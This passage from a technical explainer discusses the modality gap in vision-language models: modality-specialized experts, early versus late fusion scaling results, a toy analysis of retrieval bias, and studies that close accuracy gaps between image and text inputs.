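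This specialization suggests that the model can use modality identity to choose experts. A router is typically a linear function of the hidden state, so one that sends images and text to different experts works much like a linear modality probe, except that its output affects the model's computation. Removing the modality signal could disrupt such a router even if the content information stayed intact.

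*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) combines fixed and learned routing. Every token passes through an expert reserved for its modality and through others that a router selects from a pool shared by all modalities.

### Early and late fusion from scratch

Shukor and colleagues tested whether models that process images separately at first do worse than models that mix the modalities from the first layer, as they would if separate early processing were a serious handicap. The comparison was part of a study of 457 models trained from scratch, with up to 4 billion active parameters. The early-fusion models received image patches after a single linear projection. The late-fusion models used a separate vision encoder, which also started from random weights.

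Early fusion had a slight advantage in small models, but the difference shrank as the models grew. In both designs, the loss $L$ fell with training compute $C$ at almost the same rate:

$$L_{\text{early}}\propto C^{-0.0492}, \qquad L_{\text{late}}\propto C^{-0.0494}.$$

If these trends continued, a thousandfold increase in compute would change the ratio between the two losses by only about 0.14%. Neither mixing from the first layer nor keeping images separate at first would therefore have much advantage in loss at larger scales.

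To make the best use of 100 times more compute, the main network would need to be about 11 times larger with early fusion and about 19 times larger with late fusion. The early-fusion models trained faster and used less memory.

Every component in these experiments was trained from scratch, so the results don't show which design is better when a good pretrained encoder is available. The comparison also used loss rather than accuracy on questions about images. The experts that specialized by modality in the first layers were in early-fusion models, which suggests that even these models process images and text partly separately at first.

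### When closing the gap makes sense

The clearest reason to close a gap is a search engine that ranks pictures and text together by raw similarity. In the toy model from earlier, an image is $c+\tfrac12 m$ and a text is $c-\tfrac12 m$. If the query is a text with content $c_q$, its inner products with a text and with a picture that both have content $c$ are

$$c_q\cdot c+\tfrac14\lVert m\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_q\cdot c-\tfrac14\lVert m\rVert^2.$$

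A text always gets an advantage of $\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2$ over an equally relevant picture. If $m$ is long enough, every text ranks above every picture. When the collection contains only pictures, they all get the same penalty, so their order doesn't change. This may be why closing the gap usually made little difference to the results of Dhimoïla and colleagues' retrieval tests.

A transformer doesn't have this problem in the same form, because its attention heads can learn to ignore the offset $m$ or to use it. Models with separate weights for each modality also perform well, which shows that good performance doesn't require the modalities to have similar representations.

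Some work on closing the "modality gap" refers to a difference in accuracy rather than a separation between representations. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with matching images and found that accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points with one replacement and by about 20 with more. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) gave models the same questions as text and as pictures of text, then trained them on the pictures paired with the reasoning they had produced for the text versions. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictures of math problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, about the same as on text.

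Training only the language model worked as well as training it together with the vision encoder. The encoder's output stayed the same when only the language model was trained, so the model could triple its accuracy without receiving image features that were more like words. An accuracy gap is a good reason to change the training, but it doesn't show that image and text vectors need to move closer together.

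A designer who finds that a probe reads modality perfectly in the early layers has learned that later layers could use that information. The finding alone isn't a reason to change the architecture. A better test would train two copies of a model like LLaVA on the same data, one of them with an added penalty on the distance between the average image and text states in an early layer:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L}+\beta\,\lVert\mu_I-\mu_T\rVert^2.$$

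Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training loss and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If separation hinders fusion, the second copy should answer questions about images better, and attention knockout should show that it relies on image content in earlier layers. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.
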